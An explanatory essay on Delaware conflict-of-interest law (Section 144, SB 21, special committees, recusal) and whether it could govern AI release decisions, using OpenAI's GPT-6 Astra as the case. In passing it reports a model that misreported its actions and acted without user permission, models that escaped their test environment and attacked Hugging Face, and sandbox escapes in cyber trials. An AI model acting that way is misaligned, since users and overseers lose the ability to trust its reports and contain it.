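# Recusal and special committees for AI safety decisions in which the chief executive has an interest

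## What is a threshold decision, and what does a chief executive stand to gain from it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names levels of such abilities and the safeguards each level requires. A threshold decision applies the policy to one model, determining whether it has reached a named level and whether, given that level, the company may train it further, use it internally or release it. The executives who make these decisions also run a business that earns money from releases. Corporate law has procedures for people who must decide a matter in which they have a personal stake. The best known is recusal, in which the conflicted person withdraws from the decision. Whether such procedures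 could work for AI safety is a newer question, and two decisions that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made in September 2026 illustrate it.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. No earlier model had reached that level. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also escaped a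 hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. By its own measurements, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests (which use prompts that try to get a model past its restrictions), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model that month and at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

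OpenAI's second decision was the opposite. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* relays the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. The model completed demanding tasks better than its predecessors but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model does what people want. It did not always report its actions honestly, and it sometimes acted without the user's permission. These reasons concern behaviour rather than a capability level, but the decision was again whether to release a model.

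It is not publicly known who made the two decisions. OpenAI writes "we" throughout *Path to Astra*, and the press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra credit the company as a whole. Formally, OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reserves all final decisions for the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Neither the announcements nor the press accounts show whether Altman decided himself, what his internal advisers recommended, or whether a board committee looked at either decision beforehand. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the shelving in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but added that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

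### From test result to release

Usually, staff run the tests, an internal group advises, an executive decides, and a board body may review the decision. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on each model that the framework covers and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed one, or needs deeper study. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could come about and how well the protections work. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger protections, and the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The committee's chair has testified that the committee twice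 formally requested a delay.

The advisory group has little independence from the person it advises. The chief executive or delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words has no power to "filibuster". A sensible reason for such a clause is that a slow committee could otherwise delay an urgent response. If the chief executive withdrew only from the final decision, the advice would still come from people the chief executive had chosen.

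Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgment as well as test scores, starting with the choice of what to test. The framework covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that earlier safeguards do not address, and the advisory group decides unclear cases. The group also chooses when to order a "deep dive", a slower investigation that may involve human experts or outside laboratories. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A company that stops testing early will therefore tend to underestimate how dangerous its model is.

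Somebody then has to interpret the results. OpenAI calls this a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, both in the 2025 framework and in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document written to meet Californian and European law. A purely numerical rule would probably be worse, because Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence, given the doubts about its training data, and the experts' browser attack was much stronger evidence. Still, the Critical definition depends on words like "many" and "hardened", which two honest people could interpret differently. Someone with money at stake could favour one interpretation without noticing. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold, as a precaution, when it could not rule that out.

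The test for safeguards is looser still. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI puts no number on this. A forum review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice at the High level, one step below Critical, even though OpenAI lists example safeguards for that level. OpenAI had specified none for Critical models. It had committed to halting further development until it specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objects that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without that update. The coalition has a cause to argue, but OpenAI's own statements support it on this point, since the company was still promising to revise the document in mid-August. OpenAI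 could answer that it described Astra's safeguards in detail before release. Even so, whoever decided that a refusal rate of 91.5% was enough had no earlier written standard to compare it with.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, raises the same questions before release, when fewer people can see what happens. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was evaluating internally broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That harm did not require a release. Someone other than the chief executive may also make the important decisions at this stage. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required".

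Astra's history shows how much discretion OpenAI has before it releases a model. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical designation. Smaller-scale work continued under the new controls. Whether this was the halt that the framework calls for depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level and on when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI judged both. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a somewhat firmer process, in which a model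 needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move to public release. But the resulting determinations only "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

### What an executive can gain

Equity is the most obvious interest. An executive who owns shares or options gains if a release raises their value and loses if a delay lowers it. A bonus tied to revenue, the company's valuation or a launch date can have the same effect on an executive who owns no equity. Both interests grow stronger around a funding round or stock market listing, when investors put a price on the company and a missing product may lower it. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027 or sooner, though that timetable could easily change.

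The coalition also puts the equity stake of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, at close to $200 billion. This is a campaign group's figure for shares without a public market price, so it is reliable to little more than an order of magnitude, and it does not show what any executive owns. At that value, a one per cent change in the price of the company changes the Foundation's stake by about $2 billion. The Foundation's board also oversees safety, so it has an institutional financial interest in releases even if none of its members personally holds shares.

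Financial incentives can affect the strength of the safeguards as well as the release date. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though it cautioned that the cost varies substantially between workloads. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Jain described a similar tension in GPT-6.1 Astra, between a model that stays within its limits and one that gives up lazily at the first obstacle. An executive who wanted more revenue could loosen a monitor slightly without having to overrule anyone on a release.

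A chief executive who owns no shares in the company may still want to reach a market before a competitor, whether for the sake of winning or from a sincere belief that the world is safer if their company leads. OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to lower its required safeguards in response to a competitor, if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and find that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. These are real limits, but the company itself assesses whether it has met them, even though it has an interest in competing.

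Concern for reputation can give a chief executive reason to release a model or to hold it back. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that Altman said GPT-6 Astra represented a "new capability level" and would drive a boom in entrepreneurship and scientific discovery. Someone who has made promises like these has a personal reason to deliver the next model. But a serious accident would damage the same person's reputation, and perhaps a stock market listing, so self-interest can also favour caution. Self-interest might even favour a Critical designation, because it would show customers how strong the model is.

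An executive or director may also own or run a business that has contracts with the company, such as a chip supplier, a data-centre business or a customer that wants early access. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's boards after the restructuring, both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Not For Private Gain says that this may create conflicts. Its caution seems right, because a customer could want either a stronger model sooner or a safer one later. A chief executive with no shares in the company could still have several of these interests, and a conflict rule that covered only equity would miss them.

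### Having an interest and acting on it

None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI decided badly. Contracts and share registers often reveal that an executive has an interest, but outsiders can rarely establish whether the executive acted on it, and the executive may not see this clearly either. A scrupulous executive and a self-interested one could each have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. That looks like a sacrifice, and it is some evidence that the safety findings mattered. But GPT-6 Astra was already out, OpenAI had added two other models the week before, and more were on the way, so the loss may have been modest. The release of GPT-6 Astra is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI delayed parts of the work for weeks and restricted the riskiest functions, but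 then judged the result by a standard it was still writing.

Conflict-of-interest procedures avoid this difficulty because they depend on the chief executive's position rather than motive, so nobody has to accuse the chief executive of anything. Recusal may cover only the vote, or also the discussion, the preparation and any contact with those who decide. A special committee is a board committee of disinterested directors with the power to negotiate and reject a matter in which others have a conflict. A director is disinterested if he or she has no material interest in the matter and no material relationship with anyone who does. A disinterested-stockholder vote is approval by a majority of the votes cast by stockholders without a conflict. The legal definition of an interest may be narrower than the list above.

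Even directors with no personal stake in a decision ordinarily have to give stockholders' returns some weight if their company is a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. OpenAI's business has been a PBC since October 2025, but it is unusual because it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission when they decide on safety and security.

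## How does Delaware law handle decisions by people with a conflict of interest?

Delaware's legislators and judges developed its conflict-of-interest procedures for business deals. A company might buy a building from one of its directors, hire a consulting firm that its finance chief owns, or merge with a business that belongs to its largest stockholder. Someone with influence over the company then gains from the other side of the contract, and the company may pay too much or sell for too little. A company that borrowed these procedures for AI safety decisions would be using them outside the setting they were made for. Whether the rules themselves apply to the release of an AI model is a separate question.

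The board of directors of a Delaware corporation manages the company or oversees the people who do. Directors and officers owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves and deliberating sensibly, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. A stockholder who controls the company also owes duties to the other stockholders. Stockholders who believe someone has breached these duties can sue in the Delaware Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide cases without a jury, and can appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court.

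### Why the standard of review matters

Judges review most board decisions under the business judgment rule. They presume that disinterested directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, and they do not second-guess the result, even if the company lost money. A serious conflict of interest can instead lead judges to apply entire fairness, Delaware's strictest standard, under which the defendants must prove that the deal was fair. *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*, by Noreuil, Massengill and Stanger, explains that this requires both fair dealing and a fair price. Fair dealing concerns how people proposed, structured, negotiated and approved the deal, while fair price concerns its economic terms.

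The choice between these standards often decides a case long before trial. When defendants ask a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes that its factual allegations are true. Under the business judgment rule, the judge will still dismiss a complaint that describes only a bad bargain. Under entire fairness, it usually survives, because the court needs documents, witnesses and valuation experts to tell whether the negotiation and price were fair. The defendants then face a long, expensive case and may have to pay damages, so they have a strong reason to settle.

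In a dispute over Match Group, an online dating company, minority stockholders claimed that its controlling stockholder, IAC, had gained at their expense when the two businesses separated. According to the copy of the opinion that Hall Approved publishes, the Court of Chancery accepted that business judgment review applied and dismissed the complaint. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that standard in 2024 and revived the case. Neither ruling decided whether the deal was fair.

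### What Section 144 requires

Delaware's rules for conflicted deals are in Section 144 of its *General Corporation Law*, which was amended in 2025. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), usually called SB 21, shows the old and new wording. Under the old text, a conflict alone did not make a contract void if disinterested directors or the stockholders had approved it after disclosure, or if it was fair, but stockholders could still sue the directors. SB 21, which Delaware's governor signed on 25 March 2025, turned the section into a safe harbor, a procedure that bars specified claims if the company follows it. If a deal qualifies, a court may not award damages against the company's directors and officers because of the conflict, or grant equitable relief such as an injunction.

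A board that wants this protection first checks whether the deal involves a controlling stockholder. Anyone who holds a majority of the voting power or has the right to choose a majority of the board is a controlling stockholder. A smaller holder qualifies only with at least a third of the voting power and enough authority over management to have, in practice, the power of a majority owner. The statute does not define managerial authority, but Noreuil and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Mayer Brown, suggest that founder status, holding several senior roles at once and deference from other directors could all be signs of it.

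If no controlling stockholder is involved, a deal with a director or officer can qualify in any of three ways:

- **Approval by disinterested directors.** Every member of the board, or of a board committee, must know the material facts about the conflict and the deal, including any part that the conflicted person played in starting, negotiating or approving it. A majority of the disinterested directors then serving must vote in favour, in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board is conflicted, a committee must approve or recommend the deal, and it must have at least two members, each of whom the board has determined to be disinterested.
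- **Approval by disinterested stockholders.** A majority of the votes that they cast must be in favour. They must have accurate information and be free of coercion, but they can vote after the deal as well as before it.
- **Proof of fairness.** The deal must be fair to the company and its stockholders. Noreuil and colleagues expect courts to apply the familiar entire fairness test here, so a company that relies on this alternative has avoided very little.

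Delaware's rules are stricter for a controlling stockholder's deal than for a director's or officer's. The board must expressly give a committee authority to negotiate the deal, or oversee its negotiation, and to reject it. Alternatively, the deal can be conditional on a vote of disinterested stockholders. A going-private deal, in which the controlling stockholder typically buys out everyone else, needs both the committee and the vote. Proving that the deal is fair is an alternative in either case. The rules for directors' and officers' deals do not mention an express power to reject, so a committee reviewing a chief executive's deal could satisfy the statute's wording without that power.

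For companies formed since July 1996, Section 141(c) of Delaware's corporation law lets a board give a committee all of the board's authority over the business, with two exceptions. The committee cannot change the bylaws, and it cannot approve or recommend to stockholders a matter that the statute requires them to vote on, apart from the election or removal of directors. A committee can therefore make the final decision on a purchase, a contract or a product launch, if the board's resolution gives it that power.

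Even when a safe harbor applies, stockholders can ask a court to stop a deal that violates the company's charter, its bylaws, or an agreement or government order that binds the company. A company that wrote a recusal rule into its bylaws would therefore still have to follow that rule, even if it complied with Section 144. Stockholders can also sue outsiders, such as a financial adviser, who knowingly helped a director breach a duty.

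### Who counts as disinterested

Under Section 144, a director who is a party to the deal does not count as disinterested. The section also defines material interests and relationships. A material interest is a benefit, or the avoidance of a loss, that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Benefits to the company or to stockholders in general do not count. A material relationship is a family, financial, professional, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. An executive on the board whose job depends on the chief executive could have such a relationship even with no financial stake in the deal.

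If the board of a listed company has determined that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, Delaware law presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. A conflicted person's role in nominating or electing a director is not, by itself, evidence against that director. The presumption does not cover directors of private companies, though it could if the company later lists its shares.

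Delaware's judges first applied the presumption in *Ayers v. Foley* in June 2026. The plaintiff pointed to directors' pay, shared board seats, business relationships and joint investments in professional sports teams, according to *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The court found such bare allegations insufficient. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello add in *New Day, New Rules* that the judge applied the presumption beyond Section 144, to the question of whether stockholders may sue on a company's behalf. This makes the law more predictable, but stock exchange criteria are a crude way to detect loyalty to the chief executive, since a director who is a longtime friend could easily meet them.

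### From two protections to one

The present rules partly reverse a decade of case law on controlling stockholders. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), a holder of 43.4% of the company had offered to buy the rest. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp* (2014) explains that the buyer committed in its first proposal not to proceed without approval from both a special committee and a vote of the other stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court therefore applied business judgment review. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court Endorses Business Judgment Review in Controlling Stockholder Mergers* (2014) sets out the court's conditions: the buyer had to commit to both approvals from the start, the committee had to be independent, have the power to refuse and negotiate with care, and the stockholders had to vote freely and on full information.

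Clifford Chance's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms That the Business Judgment Rule Applies* (2014) warned that even when a buyer met all these conditions, defendants would normally win only after discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and give testimony. Courts have since dismissed some of these cases before discovery, as the Court of Chancery at first did in Match.

*In re Match Group* (2024) extended the demanding approach beyond buyouts. Its two main holdings were that entire fairness applied whenever a controlling stockholder stood on both sides of a deal, unless the company used both protections, and that every member of the special committee had to be independent (Gooding, O'Connor and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Entire Fairness Applicable to All Conflicted Controller Transactions*). According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Two-Condition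 MFW Roadmap to Obtain Business Judgment Review* (2024), the justices unanimously declined to offer an easier path for deals that were not full buyouts.

SB 21 created that easier path less than a year later. For most deals with a controlling stockholder, either a committee or a vote now suffices, and the company no longer has to promise the vote before serious bargaining begins. The committee rule is also less strict. The board must have determined that each member is disinterested, but only the votes of those who are in fact disinterested count, so a mistake about one member need not invalidate the whole process.

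In *Rutledge v. Clearway*, a stockholder of Clearway Energy challenged SB 21 as unconstitutional. He claimed that the company had overpaid its majority stockholder for a wind-power asset, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors* by Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) referred the constitutional questions to the Supreme Court. It listed as undisputed that a committee had approved the purchase in April 2024, that the board had found the committee's members independent under New York Stock Exchange rules, and that the stockholders had not voted on the purchase. Match would have required the defendants to prove that the price and the process were fair, but under SB 21 the committee's approval could be enough to defeat the claim. SB 21 covered the deal because it applies to past transactions, except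 those already in litigation by 17 February 2025.

The challenger argued that SB 21 took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant equitable relief and a claim that he already owned. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in February 2026. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), the justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims, though under different rules, and compared the change to an older statute that lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness. Ahmad and colleagues add that the justices did not consider an expectation that the law would stay the same to be a property right. The court ruled only on whether the legislature had the power to make the change, not on whether the change was wise.

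### Did SB 21 weaken the checks?

The critics' best argument comes from the reasoning behind the older cases. The National Law Review's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Controller Buyouts Can Be Reviewed Under Business Judgment* explains that courts thought neither a committee nor a stockholder vote was enough on its own to remove the dangers of a controlling stockholder's buyout. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. Committee members can question managers and negotiate terms, but they may feel grateful or loyal to the controlling stockholder who put them on the board. Other stockholders have no such ties, but they can only accept or reject a finished deal, based on what the company tells them. SB 21 kept the combination of committee and vote for going-private deals and dropped it for other transactions.

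The timing of an agreement to hold a minority stockholder vote also affects bargaining power. *Del. Chancery Denies Motion to Dismiss due to MFW 'Ab Initio' Failure* (2026), a post on DealLawyers.com, describes a buyout of Via Renewables that predated SB 21. The special committee repeatedly asked for a vote of the minority stockholders, but the controlling stockholder resisted while the two sides kept negotiating. The old rule penalised this delay because the controlling stockholder could agree to the vote in exchange for a lower price. Under SB 21, the company only needs to have the vote requirement in place when it submits the deal to stockholders.

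SB 21 also made it harder for stockholders to find out what happened. Stockholders often ask to inspect company records before suing, and Micheletti and colleagues explain that the law now limits them mainly to formal documents, such as minutes and board materials. To get emails, they must show a "compelling need" by clear and convincing evidence. If a conflicted executive influences colleagues informally, the minutes may contain little evidence of it.

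Supporters reply that the older rules had become too uncertain to plan around. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) credits the legislature with restoring predictability after Match. Noreuil and colleagues note that companies often lost protection through accidental or technical breaches of the timing rule, which mainly benefited litigators. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, connects the decision in *Rutledge* to fears that companies would leave Delaware for other states. The complaint about uncertainty is fair, but these commentators work at law firms whose corporate clients benefit from fewer lawsuits, so their support is poor evidence that minority stockholders are better off.

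On balance, SB 21 weakened the checks on controlling stockholders, because some deals that once had to pass a fairness test no longer do. The change may have been worthwhile if few of the lawsuits it prevented would have exposed real abuse, but there are too few decisions under the new law to tell. The required procedure changed less for an ordinary director's or officer's deal, since older cases already gave considerable weight to approval by a disinterested majority of the board.

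Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) covers *Drakes Landing*, a case about a PBC, the corporate form OpenAI also uses. The judge dismissed the claims against a special committee under a separate rule for PBCs, but added that Section 144's new protection would "almost certainly" have led to the same result. That remark was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind later courts.

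### A worked example

Suppose a company with nine directors wants to pay $400 million in cash for a smaller firm that its chief executive owns. Five of the directors are conflicted: the chief executive, the chief executive's sister, two executives who report to the chief executive, and a lawyer whose practice depends on fees from the smaller firm. The other four are disinterested. Because most of the board is conflicted, the votes of those four at an ordinary board meeting would not secure the safe harbor, and the board would need a committee.

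A special committee can be hard to create when most of the board is conflicted. Suppose five of nine directors have a conflict. Under Delaware's default rules, five directors make a quorum, and a resolution needs a majority of the directors present. If all nine attend and the five conflicted directors abstain, the resolution gets four votes out of nine and fails. If the five stay away, the board has no quorum. If one of them attends and abstains, the four disinterested directors can pass the resolution, because Section 144 allows conflicted directors to count towards a quorum. The bylaws can also set a lower quorum, down to a third of the board. A company that expects conflicts would do better to create the committee before a conflict arises.

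Suppose the board puts all four disinterested directors on the committee. The ordinary committee rules require three for a quorum and a majority of those present for a decision, so a two-to-one vote could validly approve the purchase. But that vote would not meet the safe harbor, which requires a majority of the disinterested directors serving on the committee, here three of the four. The conflicted directors also have some influence over who serves, because the statute lets the board determine who is disinterested and does not bar conflicted directors from voting on that.

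The company could use a stockholder vote instead. Say it has 100 million shares with one vote each. The chief executive holds 20 million and other conflicted people hold 5 million, which leaves 75 million disinterested shares. If the holders of 45 million of those vote, the deal needs a majority of the votes cast, which is just over 22.5 million, or 30% of the disinterested shares. The older standard for controlling stockholders' deals required a majority of all 75 million disinterested shares. That is just over 37.5 million, or about 83% of the votes cast.

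If the chief executive had a larger stake of 34 million shares and ran the company day to day, they would probably count as a controlling stockholder, and the rules would change. The committee would then need express authority to negotiate and to reject the deal, unless the company made the deal conditional on the stockholder vote. If the chief executive offered to buy out all the other stockholders, the company would need both the committee's approval and the stockholder vote. Without any of these approvals, the defendants would have to prove that $400 million was a fair price and that they had reached it fairly.

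### Leaving the vote and leaving the process

Under Section 144, a conflicted director may attend the meeting, help negotiate the deal and even vote without automatically losing the safe harbor, provided that the other directors know about it. Even a chief executive who abstains may already have proposed the purchase, set its timetable and supplied the forecasts behind the price. The committee may use those forecasts, because another part of the statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The purchase could therefore receive three votes out of four after a process that the chief executive had largely designed.

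In *Dodiya v. Franklin* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will considered a chief executive who withdrew from the vote but stayed involved in the exchange of information. The case is at an early stage, so the facts are still allegations. Michael Franklin ran Whole Earth Brands, which makes sweeteners, and secretly sent its confidential financial data to his father's investment firm. A company that his father owned and managed then offered to buy Whole Earth. Franklin recused himself from discussions of the bid and left the board meeting on 26 June 2023. The board asked him to promise in writing to stay out of the sale process and share nothing with his father. He refused, and the board put him on paid leave.

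Franklin resigned as chief executive that October but remained a director. Within weeks, the company sent him the board papers he had missed, including the special committee's mandate and an update on the investigation into his leak. He was also present when the committee reported on his father's bid. In February 2024 he recused himself again at the start of the meeting that approved the sale.

The vote itself was proper, since the court presumed that most of the board was disinterested. Goodwin's *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026) explains why the vote did not secure the safe harbor at this stage. Will held that the safe harbor requires directors to act in good faith and without gross negligence throughout the process, including in how they inform themselves, deliberate and negotiate. Poor control of information would normally be simple negligence, which the statute allows. But this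 board restored Franklin's access without any apparent safeguard, even though it knew he had leaked data and had refused to promise not to do so again. Will found it reasonably conceivable that this was reckless indifference.

The stockholder vote did not help either, although 81% of eligible stockholders had approved the sale at a 56% premium to the earlier market price. The company had told them that Franklin took no part in the process on its behalf and received no information about it from the company. Because that appeared untrue, the court treated the vote as uninformed for the purposes of the ruling.

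*Dodiya* gives boards a reason to control what a recused person sees and hears, but the standard they must meet is low. Goodwin notes that a company can keep the safe harbor without completely excluding a conflicted director, and the facts in *Dodiya* were extreme. Will also dismissed the claims against the five disinterested directors, because Whole Earth's charter shields directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care and the plaintiff had not adequately alleged bad faith. The claims continue only against Franklin and a director who had allegedly negotiated a $1.4 million consulting agreement with the buyer in secret.

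## Would Delaware law treat a threshold decision as a conflict of interest?

Delaware law usually would not treat a threshold decision as a conflict of interest. Delaware judges look for a personal interest that sets a director or officer against the company's stockholders, and an executive whose only stake in a release is company stock gains or loses along with them. The people a dangerous model might harm are mostly outsiders, and a clash between their interests and the executive's is not a conflict of interest in this sense. There can be a conflict if a release brings the executive something that other stockholders do not get, such as a bonus or orders for a firm the executive owns.

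### Is a release a dealing with an insider?

Section 144 of the Delaware Code, the safe harbor for conflicted deals, covers dealings between a company and its directors or officers, or between the company and another business in which they hold a post or a financial interest. A model release does not fit this description well, because most of the customers who buy access have no connection with the chief executive, who is on the company's side of the sales. A finding that a model has not reached a dangerous level fits even less well, because it involves no other party.

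A plaintiff could try to read Section 144 broadly enough to cover a release that triggers a director's or officer's bonus. The statute covers an "act" as well as a transaction, and acts "involving" a director or officer as well as those between them and the company, so a release arguably involves the person whose bonus it triggers. But this argument would not help the plaintiff much, because Section 144 protects defendants and does not require anyone to withdraw from a decision. Judges still apply the general duty of loyalty outside the statute, so it matters more whether they would see a disloyal interest in the decision.

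### Benefits that all stockholders share

In *Aronson v. Lewis*, Justice Moore (1984) distinguished self-dealing from a benefit that goes to the company or to all its stockholders, and Delaware judges have used that distinction ever since. Under Vice Chancellor Laster's (2024) modern version in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a director or controlling stockholder generally has an interest in a matter if he or she is a party to it or receives a benefit that the stockholders do not share in proportion to their holdings.

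This shared-benefit rule can apply even when a large sum is at stake, as in *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), one of the cases Laster discusses. A company was about to sell one of its two businesses for roughly $700 a share. Before the sale closed, it bought back retired executives' shares at their book value of $162.46, which left an extra $60 million for the remaining stockholders, including the directors. In Laster's reading, the directors still had no disqualifying interest, because they gained only as stockholders and to the same degree as the others.

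Delaware judges presume that directors who own stock are more likely to act in the stockholders' interests, and they have often said the same of stock options. Leo Strine, later the state's chief justice, wrote in 2006 that it is useful for directors to have "skin in the game". On this view, a large shareholding is a reason to trust a chief executive's judgment about a release.

The rule is sensible because if owning stock were a conflict, many boards would have nobody left to decide, or companies would have to appoint directors who lose nothing when the business fails. But the rule only compares the executive's interests with those of the other stockholders, so it does not address risks that all of them would willingly take but that could harm other people.

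An executive's interests may also differ from other stockholders' in timing. An executive who plans to sell shares soon after a release would profit from a brief rise in the price, while stockholders who keep their shares would not. Delaware law directs boards towards the company's long-term value, so a plaintiff could argue that this executive has an interest the others do not share. The plaintiff would need evidence of the planned sale, because owning shares does not show a plan to sell them.

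### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to base a legal claim on the harm that a profitable company can do to others. He argued that sensible investors own shares in many companies, so their wealth depends more on the whole economy than on Meta. Institutions, most of them broadly diversified, held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. Its directors and officers, by contrast, had large holdings in Meta itself. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, owned shares worth about $67.6 billion, which were 13.6% of the equity but carried a majority of the votes.

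According to the complaint, these leaders raised Meta's value by imposing costs on everyone else. It relied on press reports about internal documents in which Meta's staff found that heavier Instagram use worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. According to other reports, Zuckerberg refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have reduced harmful content but also engagement. The board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, and McRitchie replied that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own stock in 2021.

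He concluded that the leaders' shareholdings were themselves a conflict of interest, so the leaders had to prove that Meta's whole business model was fair. The defendants accepted that they managed Meta for the interests its stockholders had as holders of Meta stock, and argued that Delaware law required them to.

Laster agreed and dismissed the case. He held that a company's directors owe duties to its stockholders only as investors in that company. No earlier Delaware decision had said this explicitly, so he inferred it from several lines of cases. In *Revlon* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court faulted directors for protecting the company's noteholders during a sale, even though many of the noteholders were probably stockholders too. In another case, a fired chief executive who owned 15% of the company could not turn his complaint as an employee into a claim as a stockholder. Judges reviewing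 takeovers have not asked whether the seller's investors also owned shares in the buyer.

Laster also doubted that the change McRitchie wanted would do much good. Citing the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, he warned that an investor who owns every firm in an industry may prefer them all to produce less and charge more. He thought regulation was better suited than Delaware law to policing harm to society, because companies that disliked a strict Delaware rule could incorporate in another state.

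A claim about AI safety would be weaker than McRitchie's, because he complained as a stockholder. Suppose an attacker uses a newly released model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital may own no shares in the developer, and the directors of an ordinary corporation owe it no fiduciary duty. If a chief executive's shares do not create a conflict with the stockholders' other investments, they are very unlikely to create one with the hospital.

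The ruling still lets directors take safety seriously, because they may consider outsiders' interests as a means to long-term value. Laster remarks that a company will not create durable value if it becomes a pariah by harming the economy. A disinterested board that delayed a model because an accident could ruin the company would be well within its discretion. But stockholders can lose no more than their investment, however large the harm to others, so a board that considers only the company's value will give too little weight to the worst accidents.

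Directors also may not break the law for profit. Laster quotes Strine's statement that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" and rejects the theory that a company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. A director or officer who knowingly released a model in breach of a safety statute would be disloyal even without a personal stake, and recusal would not change that. But a safety framework is a company policy, so ignoring it breaks the law only if a statute makes it binding.

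### Public benefit corporations

Meta is an ordinary corporation, but OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation (PBC). The law firm Weil lists artificial intelligence among the industries in which PBCs are now prevalent. The duties of PBC directors are in Section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

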